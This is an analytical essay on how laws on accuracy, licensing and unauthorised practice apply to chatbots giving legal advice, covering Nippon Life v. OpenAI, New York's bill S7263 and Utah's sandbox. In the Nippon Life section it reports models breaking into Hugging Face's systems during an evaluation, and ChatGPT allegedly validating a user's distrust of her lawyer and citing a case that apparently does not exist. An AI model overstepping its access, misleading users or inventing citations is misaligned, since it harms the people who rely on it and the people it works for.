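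The JUSTICE survey found that many users also consult other sources, so for them a chatbot should be compared with a friend, a charity's website or a helpline rather than with no help. It could leave these users worse off by leading them to ignore better advice. A provider that wants a lower accuracy threshold because its users have nowhere else to turn should have to show that this is true.

### Limits by topic or by kind of answer

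Since the threshold depends on the harm, a regulator could let chatbots answer freely about parking and refunds but require referral for deportation or criminal charges. This fits the formula better than one minimum accuracy for all questions. But the topic of a question does not reliably show how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about a parking space may concern a fire lane, and a question about an unpaid bill may come from someone whose deadline to answer a lawsuit is tomorrow. The chatbot would have to ask follow-up questions to find this out.

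Another option is to restrict the kinds of answer a model may give. For *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held seven workshops in August 2023 with 20 legal experts, mostly practising attorneys in the United States. Each expert picked two to four of the researchers' 33 realistic questions, on matters such as housing, employment and family law, and chose how a chatbot should respond. The seven options ranged from a content warning or refusal to a recommendation on what to do. Those in between included general information and help thinking through the question.

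Most choices fell in the middle of this range. Few experts wanted the chatbot to recommend actions, and nobody chose the content warning. The experts thought a chatbot could state that drunk driving is illegal in Washington state, but should not tell a man who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car whether he had committed the offence. Some also ruled out predicting who would win a case or weighing the risks of a course of action.

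The idea the experts discussed most was that the chatbot should ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. These would help users identify the relevant facts and work out what to ask, which would address the omissions that cause many wrong answers. One participant objected that "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer." The experts did not reach a consensus. Some opposed any use of chatbots for legal questions, while those who used AI more often were more open to detailed, tailored answers.

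General information is easier to verify than advice, but the user then has to apply it. Suppose a chatbot states the right rule 98% of the time and users apply it correctly 80% of the time. About 78% of users would then reach the right conclusion, so a chatbot that applied the rule itself and was right 90% of the time would serve them better. These numbers are invented, and the workshops did not measure what users did with either kind of answer. The experts were also judging the models of 2023, and lawyers have a professional interest in keeping advice for themselves. Still, the experts had good reason to worry about missing facts, and Escher's attorneys raised the same concern about newer models three years later.

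Developers have since moved away from the experts' preference. According to Escher and colleagues, Anthropic told its chatbot in its 2023 principles to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. For the general chatbots that most people use, the company that trains the model largely decides when it should answer legal questions.

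A defensible requirement would set the accuracy threshold according to how much harm a mistake could do, and test systems separately on each kind of legal problem, using real users' questions. It would also give systems credit for asking useful follow-up questions, because a system that can only answer or refuse will do badly with people who leave out important facts. Regulators would still need to monitor the service after launch, as Utah does with its approved providers, because rare errors may not appear in any affordable test.

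### Whether any law sets a number

In the best-known American case about an AI "lawyer", the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deceptive claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

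DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, agreeing to pay $193,000 and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in January 2025, bars the company from claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". Tests or other evidence must come from professionals in the field, be conducted objectively by qualified people, and be generally accepted in the profession as accurate and reliable. The company must also keep any results that contradict its claims.

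The order against DoNotPay covers what the company says about its service and does not set a minimum accuracy for its answers. A company that gave equally poor answers but never compared itself to a lawyer would not breach similar terms. The order does not bind other companies, but it shows that a company claiming to match lawyers would in practice need to compare its service properly with them before it starts advertising.

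Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must declare that level in the instructions for use. The article does not specify a percentage, and most chatbots that answer the public's legal questions are probably not high-risk under the Act.

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its entry on justice, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The European Commission gives the example of a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases. A chatbot that tells a tenant how to bring such a claim appears to fall outside this entry because it assists the tenant,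 not the court. Cheong and colleagues wrote that the Act treats AI for "assistance in legal interpretation and application of the law" as high-risk, but the entry covers such assistance only for judicial authorities and in alternative dispute resolution. Other entries may apply to some public services, such as a system that a benefits office uses to decide eligibility.

The duty does not yet apply even to systems on the list. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the Annex III obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. The duty to tell people, including the tenant, that they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026, but a similar label did not make people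 more cautious in the experiments by Schneiders and colleagues.

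## Licensing laws and who may give legal advice

Licensing laws do not set an accuracy level either. An American court decides whether someone engaged in the unauthorised practice of law by considering whether they did work that the state reserves for lawyers and whether they had a licence. It does not need to decide whether the advice was right. If the collision at the unmarked crossing had happened in Illinois, a paid adviser without a licence might have broken the law by correctly telling the driver to reject the insurer's offer. A licensed lawyer who wrongly told the driver to accept it would not have committed this offence, although the driver could sue the lawyer for negligence.

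Clients often can't tell that legal advice is bad until it has harmed them, so states vet advisers before they start work. In Robb v. Smith (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a court document signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. As Kalish recounts, the court thought the licensing law protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

Better accuracy does not solve a chatbot's licensing problem, because a chatbot could be practising law even if it never made a mistake. Stating a general rule might not count as practising law, even if the chatbot misstated it to every user.

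### Who makes and enforces the American rules

Each state has its own rules. The legislature usually makes unlicensed practice an offence, and the courts decide what counts as practice. The Illinois definition, quoted in Nippon Life's (2026) complaint against OpenAI, covers preparing court papers and legal documents of all kinds and, in general, "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law. The Illinois statute punishes unlicensed practice as contempt of court. In New York, it is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the person poses as a lawyer and causes a loss of more than $1,000.

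People may represent themselves in court without a law license, but this exemption does not cover a friend who advises them. Kalish thinks a friend who did what ChatGPT allegedly did in the Nippon Life case would clearly have broken the law.

Bar associations, committees of lawyers, attorneys general and prosecutors can all enforce the licensing rules, depending on the state. Lawyers therefore often enforce rules that also protect their income. The rules were once looser. According to Kalish, New Hampshire gave every citizen over 21 the right to practise law in 1842, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave it to every voter. Later in the century, corporations began to do legal work without lawyers, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers.

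### From a probate book to bankruptcy software

Norman Dacey, an estate planner without a law licence, published *How to Avoid Probate!* in 1965. The book explained how to avoid probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate, by putting property in trust, and it included forms for readers to fill in. The New York County Lawyers' Association took him to court, and an appeals court held that he had practised law illegally.

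New York's highest court reversed that decision in 1967, adopting the opinion of a judge who had dissented in the lower court. The judge had reasoned that practicing law essentially means advising a particular person about a particular situation. Dacey had sold the same text to everyone and had no relationship of trust with his readers. The risk that some of them might choose the wrong form did not change the judge's conclusion.

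Parsons Technology's Quicken Family Lawyer was harder to treat as a book. The program offered more than 100 legal forms, including wills and leases, and used people's answers to its questions to suggest documents and add or remove clauses. A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court sued, and in January 1999 a federal judge banned the program from sale in Texas. The judge ruled that practicing law in Texas did not require personal contact between adviser and client. By selecting and adapting documents for the user, the program had gone beyond publishing forms with instructions.

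The Texas legislature responded within months by declaring that selling books, forms, computer software and similar products is not the practice of law if they clearly and conspicuously state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The federal appeals court then lifted the ban without deciding whether the judge had applied the old law correctly. "Computer software" may cover a chatbot, but the legislature was thinking of programs sold in boxes.

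In re Reynoso (2007) concerned a website for people filing for bankruptcy. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use it. He typed in his debts and property, and the software produced a completed petition. It placed each item in the petition, selected which property to claim as exempt from creditors, and supplied the legal citations. The website advertised the software as an expert system that knew the law.

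The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the website's owner had practised law without a licence under California law. It reasoned that the software gave personal advice even though it was automated. But the court limited its ruling to the facts before it, which included the advertising as well as the software's choices. It might have ruled differently on a program that made the same choices but was not advertised as an expert.

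### LegalZoom and automated documents

LegalZoom sells wills, company papers and other documents through online questionnaires. Customers in Missouri sued to recover their fees. In 2011 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main part of their case, and the company settled soon afterwards. The judge thought that customers could lawfully buy a blank form and fill it in themselves, but that LegalZoom prepared the document for them, which a computer could do only because people had programmed it to apply Missouri law to the customers' answers.

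South Carolina's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. It accepted a report that found that LegalZoom's software only recorded what customers typed, much as a clerk would, and that its forms resembled ones the state offered the public.

North Carolina allows websites such as LegalZoom to provide legal documents without a law licence, under conditions the legislature set in 2016, a year after LegalZoom settled with the state bar. A lawyer licensed in the state must review each blank template, customers must be able to see the document before they pay, and the website must tell them that the form does not replace a lawyer's advice. The provider also may not disclaim liability or limit the damages a customer can recover. A chatbot would have difficulty meeting the first condition because it writes new text for each user and has no template for a lawyer to review.

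### A text, or a tool that chooses

The cases differ mainly in who applies the law to the facts. Dacey's readers did this themselves. In the bankruptcy case, the software chose the exemptions, and Reynoso might not have known that he had a choice. The LegalZoom cases fall between these two. The courts disagreed about whether software that inserts a customer's answers into a prepared document is recording information or making legal choices.

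A chatbot can do all of this in one conversation. Its answer to the driver about who has priority resembles Dacey's book, but its estimate of the van driver's share of the blame and its letter rejecting the offer are more like Reynoso's petition.

The Missouri judge's reasoning does not apply directly, though, because nobody at OpenAI programmed a rule about unmarked crossings in Missouri; the model learned it from text. A court could conclude from this that no person exercised legal judgement, but it could equally conclude that a tool which composes new advice for each user is even less like a published form.

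Licensing law can also discourage companies from letting chatbots ask questions that would make their answers more accurate. In consultation experiments, Zhang and colleagues showed that models predict verdicts better after they obtain missing facts. But a chatbot that asks the driver about speed, road markings and witnesses gives advice that is more specific to one person, and the New York judge thought this specificity distinguished legal practice from a book. A cautious company might therefore have its chatbot state the general rule without asking any questions.

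### Whether advice is protected speech

Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to help poor New Yorkers facing debt-collection lawsuits. The volunteers would give free advice on completing a one-page court form made up mostly of checkboxes. Because giving this advice could break New York's licensing law, Upsolve and a pastor who wanted to volunteer sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, before the program began. They argued that the ban violated the First Amendment right to free speech.

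A federal judge agreed in 2022 and temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law against them. In September 2025, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set that order aside. It accepted that the law restricted speech when applied to the volunteers, but held that the restriction did not depend on the message they expressed. The state therefore has to meet a less demanding test. It must show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary, rather than that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest.

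The court returned the case to the lower court to apply that test, so it did not decide that Upsolve's programme was illegal or that licensing laws always pass the test. The ruling concerned human volunteers working from a short script, whereas a company defending its chatbot would first have to establish whose speech the output is, if it is anyone's.

### England and Germany

In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities: appearing in court on someone's behalf, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, applying for probate, notarial work and administering oaths. An unauthorised person who carries out one of them can go to prison for up to two years. General legal advice is not on the list, so it is not an offence under the Act for a chatbot to tell the driver to reject the insurer's offer. A service that started and ran the driver's court claim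 would risk breaking the Act, because this could count as conducting litigation.

Other English laws fill some of the gaps. Immigration advisers need authorisation under a separate act, and only a qualified person may claim to be a solicitor. But in most fields an unlicensed adviser can be careless or incompetent without breaking a licensing rule, and a client who loses money must rely on contract, consumer law or negligence.

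Germany is stricter. Its Legal Services Act, the *Rechtsdienstleistungsgesetz*, covers any activity in another person's specific affairs that requires a legal examination of the individual case. Providing these services out of court requires legal permission. Even free advice must be given under a qualified lawyer's guidance, unless the adviser is helping family, friends or people with similarly close ties.

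The Hamburg bar used this law against smartlaw, a contract generator run by the publisher Wolters Kluwer. Customers answered set questions, and the program assembled a contract from prepared passages. A court in Cologne banned it in 2019, but an appeals court lifted the ban, and in September 2021 the Federal Court of Justice agreed that the service was lawful. The program had been written in advance for typical situations and did not account for circumstances beyond them. The court compared it to a book of forms and reasoned that customers did not expect it to examine their individual cases.

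That reasoning is a stronger defence for a fixed questionnaire than for a chatbot. The driver can type that the van came from the left, that it was raining and that a hedge blocked the view, and the chatbot may discuss each point. The driver then has good reason to expect it to examine the individual case. OpenAI could still reply that the model only produces likely text and examines nothing, which is similar to its argument in Illinois.

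### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life, an American insurer with a Japanese parent, sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March 2026. The complaint gives only the insurer's side, which no court has tested.

Graciela Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, a logistics company whose staff Nippon Life insured. Some reports wrongly call her a former employee of the insurer. In 2019 she claimed disability benefits for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon Life paid until November 2021, when it decided she was no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again.

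A year later she wrote to her lawyer that the settlement might be based on errors or missing documents. He replied that it was not and that nobody could reopen the case. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The chatbot allegedly said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement.

ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion to reopen the case on the grounds that her lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page and that she had learned some of the terms only afterwards. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had begun a second lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to it.

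Published counts of her filings differ. The lists in the complaint add up to 87, with 30 in the first lawsuit and 57 in the second, not including the motion to reopen or the complaints. The 57 consist of 44 motions and similar papers plus 14 requests that the court accept facts without proof, minus one document that appears on both lists. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* gives 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, but these 30 papers belong only to the first lawsuit. National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) attributes them to both lawsuits and gives a total of at least 44. Kalish counts more than 60 and a subpoena.

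One of Dela Torre's filings cited a federal decision from South Carolina called Carr v. Gateway. Nippon Life found no such decision at that citation. When it asked ChatGPT about the case, the chatbot gave the same false citation and a summary. Nippon Life concludes in its complaint that the case exists only in Dela Torre's papers and ChatGPT's "mind". But the model may have garbled a real case, because the Illinois Supreme Court decided a Carr v. Gateway in 2011 that also concerned arbitration. As further evidence of copying, Nippon Life points to a scales-of-justice icon that appears in both Dela Torre's filings and ChatGPT's answers.

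The complaint alleges that OpenAI interfered with a contract, because it knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. It also alleges that OpenAI helped her abuse the court process by drafting papers she used to harass the insurer, and that OpenAI practised law in Illinois without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, $10 million in punitive damages, a declaration that OpenAI broke the licensing law, and an order permanently barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Such an order could affect every ChatGPT user in the state. Nippon Life did not sue Dela Torre, so she would lose only ChatGPT's help.

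### OpenAI's defence and the statute nobody pleaded

OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that ChatGPT is software, not a person, and has no legal knowledge or skill to use. It also argued that Dela Torre had the right to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with bad arguments. It said that its users agree not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

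OpenAI also argued that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or assist an abuse of process. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency, because it also praises ChatGPT as a helpful tool that advances access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, because a tool can be useful without intending anything, as a calculator is for preparing a tax return. The harder question is whether OpenAI, which designed the tool and offers it to the public, had the necessary intent.

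Nippon Life's reply therefore concentrates on the company. It argues that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The original complaint also alleges a motive, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people engaged and that encouraging Dela Torre's dispute kept her using it. This is the weakest part of the case. Scanning many users' chats for abuse does not necessarily mean that anyone at OpenAI knew about one woman's settlement, and wanting to keep users engaged is very different from wanting her to break that settlement.

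The insurer also cites legal scholars who find that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways that courts normally treat as signs of intent. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that the AI must have desired the outcome. Nippon Life then submitted OpenAI's own report on an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an evaluation. OpenAI had described the models as "hyperfocused" and willing to go to extreme lengths. That is hard to reconcile with the description of a mere word predictor, but the incident involved different models doing a different task, so it is weak evidence about what ChatGPT did for Dela Torre in 2025.

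Even if OpenAI won completely on intent, the licensing claim would remain, because the Illinois provision that the insurer Nippon Life quotes forbids practising without a licence and does not mention intent. OpenAI's better argument against that claim is that ChatGPT is not a person. Nippon Life answers that it sued the company, not the software.

Another Illinois statute, the Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, would have made that answer stronger because it expressly bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it the obvious fit. Nippon Life relied instead on the older Attorney Act, which was originally written for unlicensed individuals. The court could therefore reject the licensing claim without deciding whether a company violates the 1917 act by offering legal advice through a chatbot.

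Pierga applies a different test, from Togstad v. Vesely, a Minnesota case in which a lawyer-client relationship arose because someone received legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. She thinks a human who had helped Dela Torre as ChatGPT did would probably have practised law. That conclusion seems right, but Togstad is an awkward basis for it because the defendants were lawyers accused of malpractice. Eran Kahana, a lawyer whom she quotes, focuses on OpenAI's failure to make ChatGPT refuse, which leads towards product liability. He expects the OpenAI case to force courts and regulators to define a safe harbour for legal AI.

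In July 2026, Forrest and Caravello reported in *Containment and Counsel* that the motion to dismiss was on hold while the court considered a request to reassign the case. They cautioned that it is unclear how much ChatGPT recommended and how much Dela Torre decided herself. On 9 October 2026, the case was still pending and the court had not ruled on the motion.

### New York's bill S7263

A New York bill, S7263, would have avoided the dispute over whether software is a person. Its first version, introduced in April 2025, would have forbidden a chatbot's "proprietor" to let it give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it. The bill covered law, medicine, engineering and many other licensed professions. Capitol Fax's *Illinois court case against ChatGPT highlights problems with AI offering professional services* (2026) reproduces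 the sponsor's justification, which was to ensure that only licensed humans give professional advice.

The New York bill defined a proprietor as anyone who owned, operated or deployed the chatbot, including a government body. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the bill excluded developers that only license their technology to a proprietor. If an insurer built its chat assistant on an OpenAI model, the insurer, not OpenAI, would be liable. OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT, which it offers to the public itself.

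Anyone who suffered a loss could sue for it, and could also recover legal fees if the violation was wilful. Proprietors had to tell users that they were talking to an AI, but doing so did not protect the proprietors from liability. The sponsors wanted to stop the advice itself, which a company could otherwise have kept giving under a one-line disclaimer. Texas had made the opposite choice in 1999, when it allowed legal software if it carried a notice.

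The Senate's technology committee voted six to none to advance the bill in February 2026, according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical*. The New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) backed it, but only on behalf of the association's committee on AI. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, opposed it. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the group feared frivolous lawsuits and thought chatbots would stop giving even basic information.

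Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, set out the most detailed objections in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026). The bill's title referred to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but a chatbot could have violated the bill even if it said it was not a lawyer. The bill did not define "substantive" or make clear whether a company "permits" an answer it tried to prevent. It also borrowed a licensing rule that applies to "any natural person" and required courts to imagine that the chatbot was one. Roberts expected companies to disable legal features, which would hurt people without lawyers most.

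The objection about vagueness is strong. "The van had to yield" is substantive information in the ordinary sense, and a driver could not sensibly use a chatbot that did not provide it. The objection about the imaginary human is weaker. Judges would have had to draw the line between information and advice, but they already do so for people. Roberts also overstates the exemption for developers by giving ChatGPT as an example, because the exemption would not cover a chatbot that OpenAI runs itself.

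The sponsors rewrote the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) on 26 May 2026. The new text would bar an "operator" from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious member of a licensed profession in a way that would be illegal for a human. It drops the ban on substantive advice and the right of private individuals to sue. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. An operator would not be liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards. A notice still would not excuse impersonation. The new definition of operator no longer mentions government bodies.

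Under this version of the bill, ChatGPT could have drafted Dela Torre's motion without putting OpenAI in breach, as long as it did not pose as a lawyer. Nippon Life could not have sued under it even if ChatGPT had posed as one.

The Senate did not pass the bill in its 2026 session. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Rules Committee on 5 June without a floor vote, as it had in June 2025. The Assembly's companion bill had reached the list for a final vote on 1 June. *Legislature concludes for '26* (Roy, 2026) reported the end of the session on 5 June, and the Senate's website still listed the bill in committee in July. Unless lawmakers return to it before the two-year term ends in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

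### Laws against posing as a professional

California already has a narrower law of this kind for health care. Since January 2026, developers and deployers of AI may not use titles, phrases or design features that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. The law does not stop a chatbot from discussing a patient's symptoms, and it does not apply to legal advice.

The law firm Dechert compares New York's bill with measures in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee, which concern mental health care. Some of these measures do more than ban false claims to a professional title. The Illinois law, as Capitol Fax describes it, limits the use of AI in therapy itself, so a chatbot could break it even if it disclosed that it was a machine. Forrest and Caravello mention a New Hampshire bill that is also broader than New York's revised text.

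A ban on chatbots posing as lawyers is easy to understand, and companies can test for compliance by asking the chatbot whether it is a lawyer. The ban prevents deceptions such as an invented licence number. But a chatbot can truthfully say it is an AI and still give a driver the wrong deadline for suing an insurer. If the law covers only the false title, the driver has to seek compensation under other rules.

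## Permission under supervision for new providers

A state can also let a new provider offer legal services under conditions and withdraw permission if clients are harmed. Suppose a car insurer wants its chat assistant to tell drivers in Utah whether to accept a settlement. Utah's definition of practising law includes advising people by applying the law to their facts, so the assistant might break the licensing rules. Since 2020, the insurer could have asked the state's highest court for permission.

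### Utah's sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a trial in which a regulator relaxes some of its rules for approved companies and studies the results. The Utah Supreme Court opened the first American sandbox for legal services in August 2020. Companies could apply to offer services that would otherwise break the rules on unauthorised practice or on who may own a law firm. A small office and a volunteer committee vetted the applications, and the court made the final decision.

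The office graded each company's "innovation" as low, moderate or high. A low-innovation company might be a law firm with some outside owners. Moderate innovation meant that lawyers had some involvement in the service, and high innovation meant little or none. Companies had to report the services they provided, and the office could audit the quality of moderate- and high-innovation services. According to an evaluation by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, the office watched for three harms to clients: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise a right through ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they did not need.

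Grants paid for the program's first two years. In 2023 the court introduced fees, including $1,000 for an assessment before launch and $2,000 for an audit. In September 2024 it ordered companies to leave if they could not show they would reach Utahns poorly served by the legal market. According to LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025), the number of companies fell from 39 in 2022 to 11 by April 2025.

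The sandbox never tested a service like the insurer's assistant. One high-innovation company received permission but withdrew without launching. According to an August 2026 draft report by a working group that advises the Utah Supreme Court, such services went untested because the sandbox opened before powerful chatbots existed, and when they arrived, their developers offered them directly to the public without asking anyone for authorisation (in the papers for the court's *Workgroup Meeting*, 2026).

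The draft also concludes that two full-time employees were too few and that the office lacked technical expertise. Utah's separate AI policy office, which runs a sandbox for other industries, has five staff and has regulated only three companies since May 2024. It consulted therapists before approving a therapy app. A legal version would need specialists in every field a chatbot covered, which would be expensive for a general chatbot.

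### What a low complaint rate can show

By January 2024, companies in the sandbox had provided 76,216 services, and the office had received 14 complaints, nine of which concerned one of the three harms. *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports one complaint per 4,011 services, which would fit 19 complaints. With 14 complaints, the ratio is one per 5,444. The paper also puts the complaint rate below 0.01%, but it was about 0.018%. Its figure for complaints about harm, one per 8,468 services, is correct.

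These rates are low, but a complaint about harm reaches the office only if a client notices the harm, blames the service and takes the trouble to report it. The number of complaints is therefore

harm complaints = services × share that cause harm × share of harmed clients who complain

Nine complaints are compatible with very different amounts of harm.

| Share of services that cause harm | Harmful services | Share of harmed clients who complain |
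|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76 | 1 in 8 |
| 1% | 762 | 1 in 85 |
| 5% | 3,811 | 1 in 423 |

Many harmed clients would not have known they had reason to complain. Someone who gives up a valid claim on bad advice may never learn that it was valid. Wills and other end-of-life planning made up the largest category in 15 of the first 18 months with data, and a mistake in a will may not be discovered until after the client has died. Clients who did discover a mistake had little to gain from reporting it, because the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* warns that the office does not help resolve individual complaints.

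Complaints can still reveal faults. If three clients report the same wrong deadline, the office can investigate and warn others. But a lack of complaints can't show that a service is safe. The court recognised part of this problem in 2023, when it required companies to survey their clients. Surveys reach people who would not complain on their own, but a client who believes a wrong answer will probably report being satisfied.

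Audits can find harm that clients don't notice. The office completed three audits, all of moderate-innovation companies, and found no material or substantial harm. A larger programme could have independent lawyers review randomly chosen files. If they found no serious error in 300 files, that would support a claim that fewer than 1% of all files contain one, by the same arithmetic used for accuracy tests.

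The figures can't show whether sandbox services were safer than ordinary law firms, because nobody collects comparable data on law firms. They also provide little evidence about chatbots. Lawyers, their employees or form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement delivered 79% of the services, and other people or software delivered the rest, also with a lawyer involved. IAALS, which published the evaluation, had a stake in the findings because it had developed the model for Utah's sandbox, although Cornett and colleagues acknowledge that the data on quality are extremely limited.

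### Licences for firms and paraprofessionals

Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms and in 2021 began to license "alternative business structures", firms in which non-lawyers have a financial stake or decision-making power. The firm, its compliance lawyer, its designated principal and anyone with decision-making authority or an economic interest of at least 10% must complete approval forms, according to Holland & Knight (2025). A committee reviews the application and the Arizona Supreme Court decides whether to approve it. After launch, the compliance lawyer handles some of the oversight, and the court can revoke the licence.

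The Washington Times (2026) reports that Arizona had approved more than 150 applications by April 2026. LegalZoom holds a licence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026), the state tightened its rules in March 2026 to require firms to provide legal services themselves, rather than only refer clients elsewhere, and to serve at least some people in Arizona. Utah's reform committee wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no published figures on whether the programme had increased access to legal services.

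The State Bar of Arizona's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the licence changes who may own a law firm but not who may practise law. A chatbot company could therefore own an Arizona law firm and have the firm's lawyers use the chatbot, but the licence would not allow the chatbot to advise clients on its own.

Several states also license non-lawyers to do some legal work. Utah's licensed paralegal practitioners may work on family matters, evictions and debt cases up to the small-claims limit. They must meet an education requirement and pass an exam. The papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Full Committee Meeting* (2026) compare Utah's licence with those in four other states, all of which accept experience in place of some formal education.

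Arizona's paraprofessionals can take a case from start to finish and represent clients in court, including in some criminal cases. Oregon limits its licensed paralegals to family and landlord-tenant law and requires them to carry malpractice insurance, which pays clients for losses from professional mistakes. In Minnesota, a lawyer must supervise the paraprofessional, co-sign court papers and make sure insurance covers the work. Since December 2025, Colorado has also allowed its licence holders to question witnesses in court.

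A chatbot could meet some of these requirements. A current model could probably pass a written exam in a narrow field, although it would have to retake it after each major update for the result to mean much. Its provider could buy insurance, and a lawyer could co-sign what it drafts. Keeping the chatbot within its permitted field would be harder, because an eviction case can turn into a question about domestic violence or immigration halfway through a conversation. Because a model can't lose its livelihood for giving reckless advice, as a paralegal can, the threat of discipline would have to fall on the company or a named person.

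### Garfield.Law

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) put named people in that position when it authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025. The firm uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, from the first reminder up to the trial. According to Legal Cheek, it handles claims of up to £10,000 and charges from £2 for a "polite chaser" letter. A chatbot that only gave advice would generally not have needed this permission.

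The approval took eight months. The SRA examined how Garfield would check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. Under the limits the SRA imposed, the system can't propose case law, which prevents the most notorious kind of fabrication, invented cases, and it takes a step only after the client approves it. Co-founder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that Garfield collects the facts, drafts a letter and returns it to the client to check. The firm does not advise on the merits of a case, according to The Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*.

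Client approval works well for catching factual errors. A builder will notice if a letter demands £4,000 for a £3,000 job, but may not notice that it claims interest at the wrong rate. To catch legal errors, clients depend on the firm's own checks and on its solicitors, who are responsible for everything the system produces. The firm must also carry insurance.

These limits suit debt recovery, where the procedure is standard and many claims need no case law. They would suit the driver's question less well, because whether to accept half the repair bill is a question about the merits, which Garfield does not answer.

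The SRA planned to oversee claims more closely during the launch phase, but in its announcement it did not set a maximum error rate or promise to publish results. Authorisation is therefore evidence that the firm has suitable procedures and people who answer for mistakes, but it does not show how often the letters are right. The SRA has since authorised another firm, LawFairy. A spokesperson told the International Bar Association's *Future of law* that it did so "in the same way we authorise any law firm we regulate".

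### Proposals to change the American rules

In August 2025, the National Center for State Courts, which supports American state courts, and the Thomson Reuters Institute called on state supreme courts and bar associations to reform the rules on unauthorised practice of law. The Center's *Modernizing unauthorized practice of law regulations to embrace technology* summarises their argument that people need affordable help and AI tools could provide it. They proposed that courts either amend the rules directly, run a sandbox that leads to an amendment, or, much as England does, regulate particular legal activities instead of reserving nearly all legal work for lawyers. The two organisations held a webinar in 2026 that focused on how states should define unauthorised practice.

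In September 2025, the office that regulates Colorado's lawyers adopted a policy of not prosecuting certain legal technology providers, initially for three years. Providers qualify without applying for approval if they meet the policy's conditions, which include supervision or quality checks by a lawyer, clear notice that the provider is not a lawyer, and openness about privacy. Users must acknowledge the limits of the service. The policy does not cover matters involving incarceration, safety or child custody, and a provider that misleads or harms users can lose its protection.

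Jessica Yates, who heads the office, told the ABA Journal that the policy is for people representing themselves, for instance in a dispute with a landlord or an insurance company (*Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*). The policy governs only what her office will prosecute, so it does not prevent a private lawsuit like Nippon Life's. IAALS and Duke University have since published a toolkit for other states that want a similar policy.

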